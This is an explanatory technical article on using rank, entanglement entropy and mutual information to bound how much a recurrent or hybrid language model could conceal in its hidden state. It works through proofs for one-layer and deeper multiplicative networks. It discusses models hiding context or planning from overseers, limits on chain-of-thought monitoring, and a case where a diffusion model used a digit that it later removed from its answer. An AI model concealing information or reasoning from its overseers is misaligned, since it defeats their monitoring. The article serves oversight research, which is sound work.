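# Bounding what a recurrent model could conceal with tensor-network capacity measures

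## Recurrent models, hidden state and the tensor-network measures

A recurrent model is a program, usually a neural network, that reads a sequence one step at a time. It stores the information it needs from earlier steps in a hidden state (or "state"), a collection of numbers that it updates at each step and passes on to the next. Recurrent networks dominated machine translation and speech recognition until the late 2010s, when transformers, a different design, displaced them. In 2026, recurrent networks are in use again as parts of many of the largest openly available language models.

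In a purely recurrent model, the hidden state is the only internal route from earlier input to later output, so its size limits how much of the past can affect the future. Chains of interacting particles have a similar bottleneck, and physicists use bond dimension and entanglement entropy to measure what can pass through it. If these measures carry over to recurrent models, they might also put a bound on how much a model could conceal, whether that is something it has read and not mentioned or a plan it has not yet acted on.

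### How a model updates its state

*When Less Memory Helps* (2026), a study of selective recall in recurrent models, gives the general form:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = G(sₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, sₜ the state and yₜ the output. Training fixes the functions F and G, and the number of entries in sₜ does not grow with t. In a model with many layers, sₜ contains the states of all the layers. When a language model generates text, each token (a word or part of one) becomes its next input, so the text also carries information from earlier steps to later ones, but anyone can read it.

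The classic recurrent network, in the notation of Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, has a vector as its state and the update hₜ = σ(W_H hₜ₋₁ + W_I f(xₜ)). The network encodes the input as a vector f(xₜ), multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results, and bends each entry with a curve σ such as the hyperbolic tangent. State-space models leave out the curve. Their update is linear in the state, although its coefficients may depend on the current input. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives the recurrence for one of them, Mamba-2:

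Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The state is now a matrix. The layer uses the current input to compute a key kₜ, a value vₜ, a query qₜ and a decay αₜ between 0 and 1. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a matrix containing every entry of vₜ times every entry of kₜ. At each step, the layer multiplies the old state by αₜ, adds vₜkₜᵀ, and multiplies the new state by the query to produce the output.

Linear attention leads to almost the same formula, starting from the transformer. An ordinary softmax attention layer gives each earlier position a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√D), where q is the current query, k is that position's key and D is the dimension of both vectors. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the values. A later query may give a large weight to any earlier key, so the model has to store all the keys and values in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

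Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a plain product φ(q)·φ(k) of transformed vectors. The query then factors out of the sum over past positions j:

Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ)·φ(q)) = (Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(q)

The right-hand bracket does not depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total S, along with a second total, Σⱼ φ(kⱼ), which normalises the weights. S is a matrix of fixed size and replaces the cache. The same step cannot be done exactly for softmax, because the φ that reproduces the exponential has infinitely many entries. *When Less Memory Helps* points out that a full-attention transformer fits the general form above only if its whole growing cache counts as its state.

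A matrix of fixed size "can only hold so much", in the words of *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026), a paper on running such layers efficiently. Keys that point in overlapping directions blur each other's values on reading, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. Gated DeltaNet, a layer common in this year's models, manages the room more carefully:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

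The write strength βₜ lies between 0 and 1. When βₜ = 1 and the key kₜ has length 1, the bracketed term erases whatever the matrix held along kₜ before the layer writes the new value, so a query equal to kₜ returns exactly vₜ. In a Mamba-2 layer, the same query returns vₜ plus decayed contributions from older values.

The decay and write strength in these layers depend on the layer's input, not its state. *When Less Memory Helps* observes that one such layer therefore cannot adjust what it saves based on what it has already stored. Two layers can, because the lower layer can pass a stored cue to the upper layer's gates. Older nonlinear networks such as the LSTM need only one layer for this because they compute their gates from the previous state.

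### Hybrid models and their two memories

Few large models rely on the state alone. Most are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with some softmax-attention layers. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) describes hybrids as the dominant open-weight families of 2026 and calculates the sizes of the recurrent state and the key-value cache for one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Of its 32 layers, 24 are recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) and 8 use softmax attention. The recurrent layers together hold about 12.6 million numbers, however long the text is. The cache grows by 16,384 numbers with every token and overtakes the state at 768 tokens, about a page of English.

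Much larger models follow the same pattern. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen Team (2026) described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, has 125 billion parameters and one attention layer in every four. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model that Kimi (2026) introduced in July, uses a mechanism related to Gated DeltaNet in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tested how such models behave internally, using twelve public checkpoints from four families, with up to 397 billion parameters.

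A limit on the state's capacity limits the recurrent layers of a hybrid but not the hybrid as a whole, because the model can fetch an earlier word from its cache at any later point. It can still do this with sparse attention, which reads only selected blocks of the past at each step. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses sparse attention, and *Millie 2* (2026), an account of running the model on phones, explains that by default it still keeps the attention data for every eligible block available for retrieval.

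### What a limit on the state would rule out

If two different pasts leave a purely recurrent model in exactly the same state, no continuation can reveal a difference between them, because later outputs depend only on the state and on later inputs. A three-bit state has eight possible values, so the model can distinguish at most eight classes of past. A real model's capacity in bits, called its state bits, is the number of numbers in its state times the bits used to store each one.

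This argument is exact and requires no understanding of what the network has learned, so it appeals to anyone who has reason not to trust the model. Its weakness is that the ceiling covers all the information the model carries, innocent or not. A model that summarises a contract has to carry a lot of information about the contract. It could use the same capacity for something else, and the two uses cannot be distinguished from the total alone.

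It also matters whether the concern is concealed context or hidden planning. Concealed context is information from earlier input that a model keeps without showing it in its output, such as a password from the third line of a document that the model could still reproduce a thousand words later. Hidden planning means choosing future actions or words internally before the output shows the choice, as when a model chooses the rhyme for a couplet before writing the line leading to it.

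A capacity limit directly restricts how much context a model can conceal, because the model has to store the password in its hidden state. Eight random lower-case letters need about 38 bits, and a state with fewer cannot hold every such password. Concealed plans are harder to detect with a capacity limit. A choice between two courses of action takes only one bit, and a model might store nothing at all and instead recompute the choice from the visible text at every step.

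*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives an example of a hidden step that takes very little memory. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text and then revises it repeatedly. The researchers asked it to continue a Fibonacci-like series but to write "Gold" wherever the last digit was a 3. In some successful runs, the model drafted the 3, used it to compute the following terms, and only then replaced it, so the later numbers depended on a digit that never appeared in the final answer. A decimal digit is about 3.3 bits, and a language model with a memory limit low enough to rule out hidden steps of this size could not do its ordinary work.

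One can also look for a limit on computation instead of memory. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that language models struggle to carry out complex, many-step plans entirely inside their hidden states, and treats this as a safety margin for overseers who read a model's written reasoning. The evidence comes from tests of particular models, and the margin might shrink if developers moved more of the reasoning out of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of research that does this, losing the readable trace, though Engels and colleagues consider it an open question whether the leading models will be built this way.

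Tests of that kind measure what happened on samples, so they guarantee nothing about untested inputs. A certificate is a proof that a model cannot exceed a stated limit on any input. Shin's work on storing the state in fewer bits contains both a measurement and a certificate for the resulting rounding error. If a layer's decay factor never exceeds some ᾱ below 1, and no single rounding changes the state by more than δ, then errors fade at least as fast as ᾱ, ᾱ², ᾱ³ and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ/(1 − ᾱ). This holds for every input that meets the conditions. The bound was valid but a poor guide to what the network did. The measured error stayed far below it, mainly because the bound assumes a fresh error at each step, whereas rounding an already rounded number changes nothing. The bound also suggests that the layers with the slowest decay should suffer most from coarse storage, but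 Shin found no such pattern (correlations of −0.08 and +0.13 in two models).

### The matrix across a cut

A cut divides a sequence at one position into a past and a future. The values of a function of the whole sequence, such as the probability a model assigns to it, form a matrix with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future. Like any matrix, it is a sum of terms σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is a pattern over pasts, vᵢ is a pattern over futures, and the singular value σᵢ ≥ 0 is the weight of the pair. The uᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

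At rank 1 the function is a single product g(past) × h(future). The past then scales the function's values for all futures by the same factor, so it cannot change their relative sizes. If the function is a probability, past and future are independent. Levine and colleagues use the separation rank, a version of the rank that also applies to continuous inputs. It is the smallest number of such products that sum to the function.

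These matrices are enormous. For a chain of 100 two-valued positions the function has 2¹⁰⁰ values, about 10³⁰, as QuantumGhent's *Tensor Network States*, an online tutorial, works out. The remedy is to split the array at one position after another by singular values, which leaves a chain of small arrays, or tensors. Physicists call the chain a matrix product state, and mathematicians a tensor train:

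f(x₁, …, xₙ) = lᵀ A₁(x₁) A₂(x₂) ⋯ Aₙ(xₙ) r

Each position has one small matrix for each value that its item can take. The sequence selects one matrix per position, and multiplying these matrices between a fixed row vector lᵀ and a fixed column vector r gives a single number. Neighbouring matrices share an index, called the bond, and the size of that index is the bond dimension D. At any cut, the left side multiplies out to a row of D numbers and the right side to a column of D numbers, so the rank across the cut is at most D. With D = 4, a hundred two-valued positions need no more than about 3,200 numbers. The count is this low only because D is small. *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States* (2017), which applied the method to ordinary data, notes that a chain with unrestricted bond dimensions can represent any probability distribution over bits.

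Multiplying the chain from left to right is a recurrent computation in which the row vector is the state and each new item selects the matrix that updates it. *Conditional Information Flow and Neural Representability of One-Dimensional Rotated Cluster States* (2026) builds a trainable recurrent model this way. *From Tensor Network Quantum States to Tensorial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a recurrent network with a linear memory update can represent any matrix product state exactly. The physics and recurrent models are therefore mathematically linked, at least where the update is linear.

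The rank counts the terms in the sum and ignores their weights. Entanglement entropy takes the weights into account. Square the singular values, divide by their total so that the results pᵢ add up to 1, and compute

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is zero when the matrix consists of a single term. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the rank, when all the terms have equal weight, so it cannot exceed log₂ D. *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* (2025) applies this bound to recurrent networks with a linear update. *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States* (2021) uses the entropy to measure how strongly the later part of a sequence depends on the earlier part.

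The word "entanglement" comes from physics, but the entropy is only a mathematical tool here, and nothing in the models is quantum. In *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the models "entirely classical systems". Their study also shows that the formula can be applied to any matrix. They applied it to the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights and to tables of attention between words, so their entropies describe the structure of those matrices, not how much text a model remembers.

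Mutual information, the last of the measures, comes from communication theory. It is the number of bits that the past tells about the future, averaged over a distribution of sequences:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

with the sum running over all pasts a and futures b. It depends on how often each sequence occurs, and a dependence that shows up only in rare sequences adds little to it.

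### An example: repeating two bits

Let a sequence consist of two random bits followed by two bits that must repeat them, and cut it in the middle. The matrix of probabilities is:

| Past | Future 00 | Future 01 | Future 10 | Future 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

All four singular values are 1/4, so the rank is 4. After squaring and normalising, each pᵢ is 1/4, so the entanglement entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each permitted pair has probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if the halves were independent. The log of this ratio is log₂ 4 = 2 for every permitted pair, so the mutual information is also 2 bits.

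As a matrix product state, the same function has bond dimensions 2, 4 and 2. After the first bit, the state vector needs two entries, one for each value of the bit. After the second, it needs four, one for each possible pair. The chain then checks the third bit against the first, which it no longer needs to store, and the fourth against the second. A chain with bond dimension 3 in the middle cannot compute this function, whatever its entries, because its matrix across the middle cut has rank at most 3 and the function's has rank 4. We can therefore rule it out without running it.

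The measures agree here because the repetition is perfect. Suppose instead that the last two bits copy the first two one time in ten and are otherwise random.

| Last two bits | Rank | Entanglement entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeat the first two | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Repeat one time in ten, otherwise random | 4 | 0.24 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Always random | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

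The rank stays at 4 however faint the copying becomes, while the other two measures fall by different amounts. The entropy also depends on whether the matrix contains probabilities or amplitudes, whose squares are the probabilities. Physicists usually use amplitudes. If the matrix contained the square roots of the probabilities instead, the middle row's entropy would be 0.07 bits.

The singular values in that middle case are 0.25, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025. The usual way of compressing the chain would keep the large one and drop the three small ones. This leaves a matrix with 1/16 in every cell, in which all futures are equally likely after every past. The large term describes the part of the behaviour that needs no memory, and the three small ones contain all of the copying.

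## A one-layer multiplicative network, where bond dimension is an exact limit

The number of hidden units limits the rank across a cut only if the network combines its state with its input in the right way. The classic recurrent network adds the two and applies a curve, which makes the rank hard to control. Levine and colleagues studied a close relative, the recurrent arithmetic circuit, which multiplies them:

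hₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ (W_I f(xₜ)),  yₜ = W_O hₜ

The sign ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The state hₜ has R entries, one for each hidden unit, and the encoded input f(xₜ) has M. The researchers chose this network because its algebra is tractable, but similar recurrent networks, which apply a nonlinear function after multiplying state and input, had already outperformed many standard designs.

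### From the network to a matrix product state

Multiplying a vector entry by entry is the same as multiplying it by a diagonal matrix, so each step of the network is a single matrix multiplication:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁,  where A(x) = diag(W_I f(x)) W_H

A(x) is an R × R matrix that depends only on the current input. After T steps, the network computes one of its output scores with a row w of W_O:

y = w A(x_T) ⋯ A(x₂) A(x₁) h₀

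This is a matrix product state with bond dimension R, written from right to left. Now place a cut in the middle and group the factors:

y = [w A(x_T) ⋯ A(x_{T/2+1})] · [A(x_{T/2}) ⋯ A(x₁) h₀]

The right bracket is the state at the cut, which depends only on the past, and the left bracket depends only on the future. As in any matrix product state, the separation rank is at most the bond dimension R, for any weights and sequence length.

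Two hidden units are enough to track whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Let W_H be the identity matrix, let h₀ = (1, 1), and let W_I be such that reading a 0 multiplies the state by (1, 1) and reading a 1 multiplies it by (1, −1). The second entry is +1 after an even number of 1s and −1 after an odd number, so the readout ½(first entry + second entry) is 1 for even and 0 for odd. The readout's matrix has rank 2 across every cut, so one hidden unit would not be enough. The limit restricts how many distinctions the network can carry but not how long it can carry them, so a network with two units could carry a one-bit plan indefinitely.

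Levine and colleagues prove that the bound is usually attained. For almost all weights, the separation rank between the first and second halves of the sequence is exactly

min(R, M^(T/2))

provided that the M components of f are linearly independent and square-integrable. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so a network with random weights attains the bound with probability 1.

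The proof represents the tensor network as a graph, with a node for each tensor and an edge for each index. If removing a set of edges separates the inputs of the first half from those of the second, the function factors through those edges, and its rank cannot exceed the product of their dimensions. The tightest bound comes from the set with the smallest product, called the minimal cut. In a chain, the minimal cut is either the middle bond, whose dimension is R, or all T/2 input edges on one side, whose dimensions multiply to M^(T/2). With 20 hidden units and M = 2, the rank is 8 for sequences of length 6, 16 for length 8, and 20 from length 10 onwards.

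An earlier theorem on tensor networks shows that the rank reaches the minimal cut for almost all weights. The rank can drop below the cut only where certain polynomials in the weights are zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of zero volume.

### From rank to bits

Suppose the model defines a probability distribution over sequences, so that the matrix across the cut contains the joint probability P(a, b) of each past a and future b. If this matrix has rank D, the mutual information between past and future is at most log₂ D bits.

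This is easy to see when the matrices in the chain have no negative entries. The chain then amounts to a hidden Markov model that is in one of D hidden states at the cut, and the past affects the future only through that state. With negative entries there may be no such states, so the general case needs a proof.

Leave out pasts and futures that never occur, and rescale the matrix by the probabilities P(a) and P(b) of each half on its own:

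Q(a, b) = P(a, b) / √(P(a) P(b))

Multiplying rows and columns by nonzero numbers does not change the rank, so Q also has rank D. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] ≤ log₂ Σ P(a, b)² / (P(a) P(b)) = log₂ Σ Q(a, b)²

The last sum equals 1 + χ², where χ² (chi-squared) = Σ (P(a, b) − P(a)P(b))² / (P(a)P(b)) is a standard measure of how far a distribution is from independence. The sum of any matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values, so 1 + χ² is the sum of the squared singular values of Q, at most D of which are nonzero.

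None of them exceeds 1. Each singular value has the form Σ u(a) Q(a, b) v(b) for some unit vectors u and v, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ P(a, b) · [u(a)/√P(a)] · [v(b)/√P(b)] ≤ √(Σ u(a)²) · √(Σ v(b)²) = 1

The step uses the fact that summing P(a, b) over all futures b gives P(a), and summing over all pasts a gives P(b). A sum of at most D terms, each at most 1, is at most D, so I ≤ log₂(1 + χ²) ≤ log₂ D.

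Each step can be loose, as in the example of two bits that the future repeats one time in ten. There Q has singular values 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so 1 + χ² = 1.03 and the chi-squared bound is 0.043 bits. The true mutual information is 0.02 bits, and log₂ D is 2 bits. The chi-squared bound is much closer, but it depends on how often each sequence occurs. Only log₂ D can serve as a certificate, because it follows from the architecture alone.

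The bond-dimension limit is also far stricter than a count of state bits. A network with 4,096 hidden units, each stored in 16 bits, has 65,536 state bits, yet its past and future can share at most 12 bits. In the earlier case of a password of eight lower-case letters, let C(a, b) be the probability that the network writes b after reading password a in an otherwise fixed text. This table has rank at most 4,096, and each row adds up to at most 1, so it has at most 4,096 nonzero eigenvalues, none larger than 1 in size. The diagonal entries are the chances of reproducing each password correctly, and their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at most 4,096. There are about 209 billion such passwords, so the network's chance of reproducing a randomly chosen one is at most about 1 in 51 million, although it might reproduce 4,096 particular passwords every time.

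The state itself may still contain the password. Consider a state (1, u) in which each new bit x replaces u by (u + x)/2. The update is linear in the state, and with exact arithmetic u is a binary fraction whose digits record every bit the network has read. But if the probability of every future is linear in (1, u), the output is always a mixture of two fixed distributions in proportions set by u. Someone who reads the output learns at most one bit, which is which of the two distributions it came from. The limit of log₂ D therefore applies to the text that a model generates. It does not apply to an interface that also gives out precise probabilities, because someone who saw the exact values could work out u and recover the whole past.

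### Squared amplitudes

If the matrix product state contains amplitudes ψ(a, b) instead of probabilities, the argument above gives a limit of nearly 2 log₂ D, because squaring a matrix entry by entry can raise its rank from D to D(D + 1)/2. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*, give a tighter one:

I ≤ S ≤ log₂ D

where S is the entanglement entropy of the amplitudes. They treat ψ as the quantum state of two systems, one for the past and one for the future. Looking up the past and the future then amounts to measuring each system separately, and a known result of quantum theory is that two such measurements cannot share more information than the entanglement entropy.

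The first inequality fails if S is the entropy of the probability matrix. Suppose that half the time past and future are both blank, and that otherwise the past is one of 1,024 equally likely passwords, which the future repeats. The mutual information and the entropy of the amplitudes are both 6 bits. The entropy of the probability matrix is only 0.02 bits, because squaring its singular values makes the one large value far outweigh the 1,024 small ones combined. An auditor who used this entropy would understate the shared information by a factor of nearly 300.

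Convy and colleagues add that the inputs must be orthogonal, so in effect each symbol needs its own coordinate. They offer the inequality only as a rule of thumb for overlapping inputs.

### Weighted automata and the smallest possible state

Computer scientists study the same chains under the name "weighted automata". A weighted automaton is a matrix product state that uses the same matrices at every position, so it can assign a number f(s) to a string s of any length.

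The past-future matrix of f, called the Hankel matrix H, has a row for every possible beginning u, a column for every possible ending v, and entries f(uv). H is infinite, but its rank may be finite, and that rank is the smallest number of states (entries in the state vector) with which a weighted automaton can compute f. *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) gives the argument in both directions. An automaton with k states factors H through k dimensions, as in the bracketed product above, so the rank is at most k. Conversely, if H has rank k, any factorisation H = PS through k dimensions gives an automaton with k states that computes f. Its matrix for each symbol σ is P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where H_σ has entries f(uσv) and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Its first and last vectors are the row of P and the column of S for the empty string.

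Rabusseau, Li and Precup carried this over to neural networks in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018). The recurrent arithmetic circuit is a special case of their linear second-order networks, whose update is linear in the state and linear in the input. A longer paper, *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020), shows that on discrete symbols these networks and weighted automata can compute exactly the same functions. The 2018 paper also proves that one can reconstruct a minimal network with n hidden units exactly from a finite part of its Hankel matrix, as long as that part has rank n.

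In principle, then, an auditor could find a lower bound on such a network's memory by querying it, without seeing the weights. Queries give only a lower bound because they cover a finite part of the matrix, and the whole matrix may have a higher rank. To show that the network carries no more than this, the auditor also needs an upper limit on the number of hidden units, which has to come from the design.

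### Entanglement entropy in a trained network

*Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States* reports how much of the permitted entropy a trained arithmetic circuit uses. The researchers trained one-layer circuits to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, with 40,000 reviews for training and 10,000 for testing. They shortened or padded each review to 50 words and represented each word by a vector of four numbers. For each network size, they averaged over 50 training runs with different random starting weights.

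Training worked only with constants, known as biases, added to both factors of the product, because long products of untrained weights tend to vanish or explode. The mapping still holds, because appending a fixed entry of 1 to the state and to the input absorbs the biases, and the bond dimension becomes R + 1.

In one set of runs, the researchers fixed the word vectors in advance. Accuracy and entropy then rose together until the bond dimension reached about 20, and both levelled off there. The entropy settled at 2.53 bits, compared with a ceiling of log₂ 20 = 4.32. (The paper compares this ceiling with 1.17 bits, a figure that belongs to the other set of runs.) In larger networks the singular values fell along the same exponential curve, so the extra units added almost nothing. In the other set, the word vectors trained along with the network:

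| Word vectors | Bond dimension | Entropy | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | about 20 | 2.53 bits | 91.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained with the network | about 5 | 1.17 bits | 98.3% | 90% |
| Trained with the network | about 20 | about 0.9 bits | about 98.5% | 90.5% |

With trained word vectors, the entropy peaked at a bond dimension of about 5 and then fell while test accuracy rose slowly. Training had moved the vectors for opposites such as "boring" and "interesting" apart, so the vectors themselves handled part of the task. Using longer fixed vectors instead raised the entropy, which levelled off at 3.87, 4.86 and 5.09 bits with 8, 16 and 32 numbers per word.

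None of these entropies limits the information that the network carries about the words. The inequality of Convy and colleagues does not apply, because the vectors for ten thousand words cannot all be orthogonal in four dimensions. The researchers also closed the chain with a vector of ones instead of the trained readout, reasoning that the choice matters little far from the ends. Their entropies describe the trained weights and suggest that a network may use much less than its limit allows, even where that limit is exact.

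Film reviews are an easy test because a few words are enough to classify most of them. Even the smallest networks with fixed vectors classified 84.7% of the test reviews correctly. Predicting text takes far more memory. Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, estimated the mutual information between neighbouring stretches of text in 600 Wikipedia articles and found that it grows almost in proportion to their length. Since I ≤ log₂ D, the bond dimension would have to grow exponentially. If two long passages shared 100 bits, a faithful model would need about 10³⁰ hidden units. Lu and colleagues conclude that one-dimensional tensor networks cannot describe long texts efficiently. The limit that bond dimension sets on this network's memory therefore makes it a poor language model, even though the same limit makes it easy to certify.

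### The conditions for an exact limit

The arithmetic circuit can represent only matrix product states whose matrices have the form diag(W_I f(x)) W_H. The network in *From Tensor Network Quantum States to Tensorial Recurrent Neural Networks* can represent any matrix product state. Its memory update is hᵢ = Mᵢ(xᵢ) hᵢ₋₁, with a freely chosen matrix for each position and symbol, and the number of memory entries equals the state's bond dimension. The matrix product state stores amplitudes, so the probability of the next symbol is proportional to a quadratic expression in the memory, h†γh. The matrix γ sums the squared amplitudes of every possible continuation, so the network can generate one symbol at a time from exactly the distribution that the matrix product state defines.

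The converse does not hold. The researchers trained γ as a free parameter in their experiments, and the resulting network can represent functions that no matrix product state of the same bond dimension can. The memory update is still linear, but the memory's size no longer guarantees a limit of log₂ D.

Besides a linear memory, the exact limit therefore requires a single layer, so that each input enters the product only once. In a stacked network, the lower layer's state goes both to the next step and to the layer above. Levine and colleagues prove that no tensor network can copy an arbitrary vector in this way, and with two layers the rank can grow with the length of the sequence. The update must also be multilinear, meaning linear in the state and in the encoded input separately, because applying a nonlinear function to the state is not a matrix multiplication.

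The readout must also be linear in the state or, for amplitudes, quadratic with the γ that the chain determines. Language models fail this condition because they convert scores called logits into probabilities with a softmax. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found that the past-future matrices of several models' logits are close to low rank, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) notes that the logits have much more structure than the probabilities. Low-rank logits can still produce high-rank probabilities, so they do not imply the log₂ D limit on what the generated text can reveal.

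## Deeper and nonlinear networks, where the limit from bond dimension fails

Adding a second layer is enough to break the one-layer limit. In the two-layer arithmetic circuit of Levine and colleagues, the first layer works as before, and the second layer takes the first layer's state as its input:

gₜ = (W_H gₜ₋₁) ⊙ (W_I f(xₜ)),  hₜ = (V_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ (V_I gₜ),  yₜ = W_O hₜ

The states g and h each have R entries. The recurrent network uses each gₜ twice, to compute hₜ and to compute gₜ₊₁, so it needs two copies of gₜ. No tensor network can make these copies, because a tensor network acts linearly on any vector v put into it. Doubling v doubles the output of a tensor network, but it multiplies the pair of copies, v ⊗ v, by four, because the entries of v ⊗ v are products of two entries of v.

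Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding in the inputs once for each place where the computation needs a copy. The two-layer circuit then becomes T one-layer chains, with lengths from 1 to T, joined by the second layer. A cut in the middle of a single chain crosses one bond, but in the two-layer circuit it crosses one bond in each of the T/2 chains longer than T/2, plus the second layer's own bond.

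### The rank of a two-layer circuit

For almost all weights, Levine and colleagues prove, the separation rank between the first and second halves of the sequence is at least

C(r + T/2 − 1, T/2),  with r = min(M, R)

where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose b things out of a. M is again the number of entries in the encoded input.

The coefficient comes from counting products. Let g and h be the states of the first and second layers at the cut. Each later step multiplies the second layer's state by another linear function of g. After T/2 steps, every term of the output contains one entry of h and T/2 entries of g. The order of the entries does not matter, so with R = 2 and two steps the possible products of entries of g are g₁², g₁g₂ and g₂². In general, the number of products is the number of ways to choose T/2 items from R kinds with repetition, which is C(R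 + T/2 − 1, T/2).

As in the one-layer proof, finding one choice of weights that reaches this rank is enough to show that almost all weights do. The proof uses weights that make the past-future matrix, in effect, a matrix of rank r with every entry raised to the power T/2. Each side of the factorisation then contains a square block of the right size whose determinant is not zero.

Their theorem is a lower bound, which is what one needs to show that depth helps. A certificate needs an upper bound, and the same counting supplies one. The output is a sum of products, each with a factor that depends only on the past (one entry of h times T/2 entries of g) and a coefficient that depends only on the future. The separation rank is therefore at most R · C(R + T/2 − 1, T/2), for any weights. With R = 10 and M at least 10:

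| Sequence length T | One layer: rank | One layer: log₂ of rank | Two layers: rank at least | Two layers: log₂ of rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 92,378 | 16.5 to 19.8 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 12.6 billion | 33.5 to 36.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | 62.4 to 65.7 bits |

The rank grows rapidly, but its logarithm, which limits the shared information, grows slowly. Increasing the length from 20 to 100 only doubles the logarithm. For a fixed number of units, the logarithm grows like (r − 1) log₂ T. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (Levine, Sharir and colleagues, 2018) describes the same contrast in terms of entropy. The entropy of a one-layer circuit cannot exceed a constant, whereas the greatest entropy that a deep circuit can reach grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the shorter side of the cut.

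The lower bound can also be weak. If the encoded input has only two entries, then r = 2 and the theorem guarantees a rank of just T/2 + 1, no matter how many hidden units the network has.

So a deeper multiplicative network still has a limit, but the limit depends on how much text is still to come. If the output is the joint probability of the whole sequence, the argument that gave log₂ D for one layer also applies to the new rank. The ceiling was 12 bits for one layer of 4,096 hidden units. For two such layers and 1,000 steps after the cut, it is about 3,650 bits, enough for more than ninety random eight-letter passwords. It rises with every further step until it exceeds the number of state bits, which is then the tighter limit and holds at any depth.

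### Three layers and more

With a third layer, the copying compounds. Levine and colleagues prove that a network of L layers contains the basic connection between the two halves p = C(T/2 + L − 2, L − 1) times. This is T/2 for two layers, and for three layers it is roughly half the square of T/2. They conjecture that the rank is then at least

min{ C(r + p − 1, p), M^(T/2) }

The second term is the size of the matrix, which no rank can exceed. With r = M = 10 and three layers, the conjectured rank at T = 20 is the full 10¹⁰, so the network would be able to represent dependencies as complex as those of any function of such sequences. At T = 100 the conjectured rank is 2.5 × 10²², or 74 bits.

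The missing step is a proof that raising the entries of a matrix to the power p produces as high a rank as the count of products allows. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2019), a master's thesis from the same group, lists this as an open problem, and no later proof appears to have been published. The gap matters little to an auditor, because the proved two-layer bound is enough to show that R is no longer an upper limit. That bound also holds for deeper networks, since the extra layers can be set to do nothing of interest. Counting products also gives an upper limit for three layers, about 111 bits at T = 100 with ten units per layer.

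### Tests on ordinary recurrent networks

The results so far apply to circuits that combine signals by multiplying them. Levine and colleagues tested whether depth has the same effect in networks that add signals and then apply a nonlinear function. They trained networks with one, two and three layers on two artificial tasks, using orthogonal weight matrices, which keep signals from fading or exploding over many steps.

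In the copying task, the network reads 30 random characters from an alphabet of 32, waits through a delay filled with blanks, and then has to reproduce the characters. This takes 150 bits of memory. The researchers recorded the longest delay at which the network still got at least 99% of the characters right. At every network size they tried, three layers handled longer delays than two, and two longer than one. Some of the small shallow networks could not reproduce the characters even without a delay.

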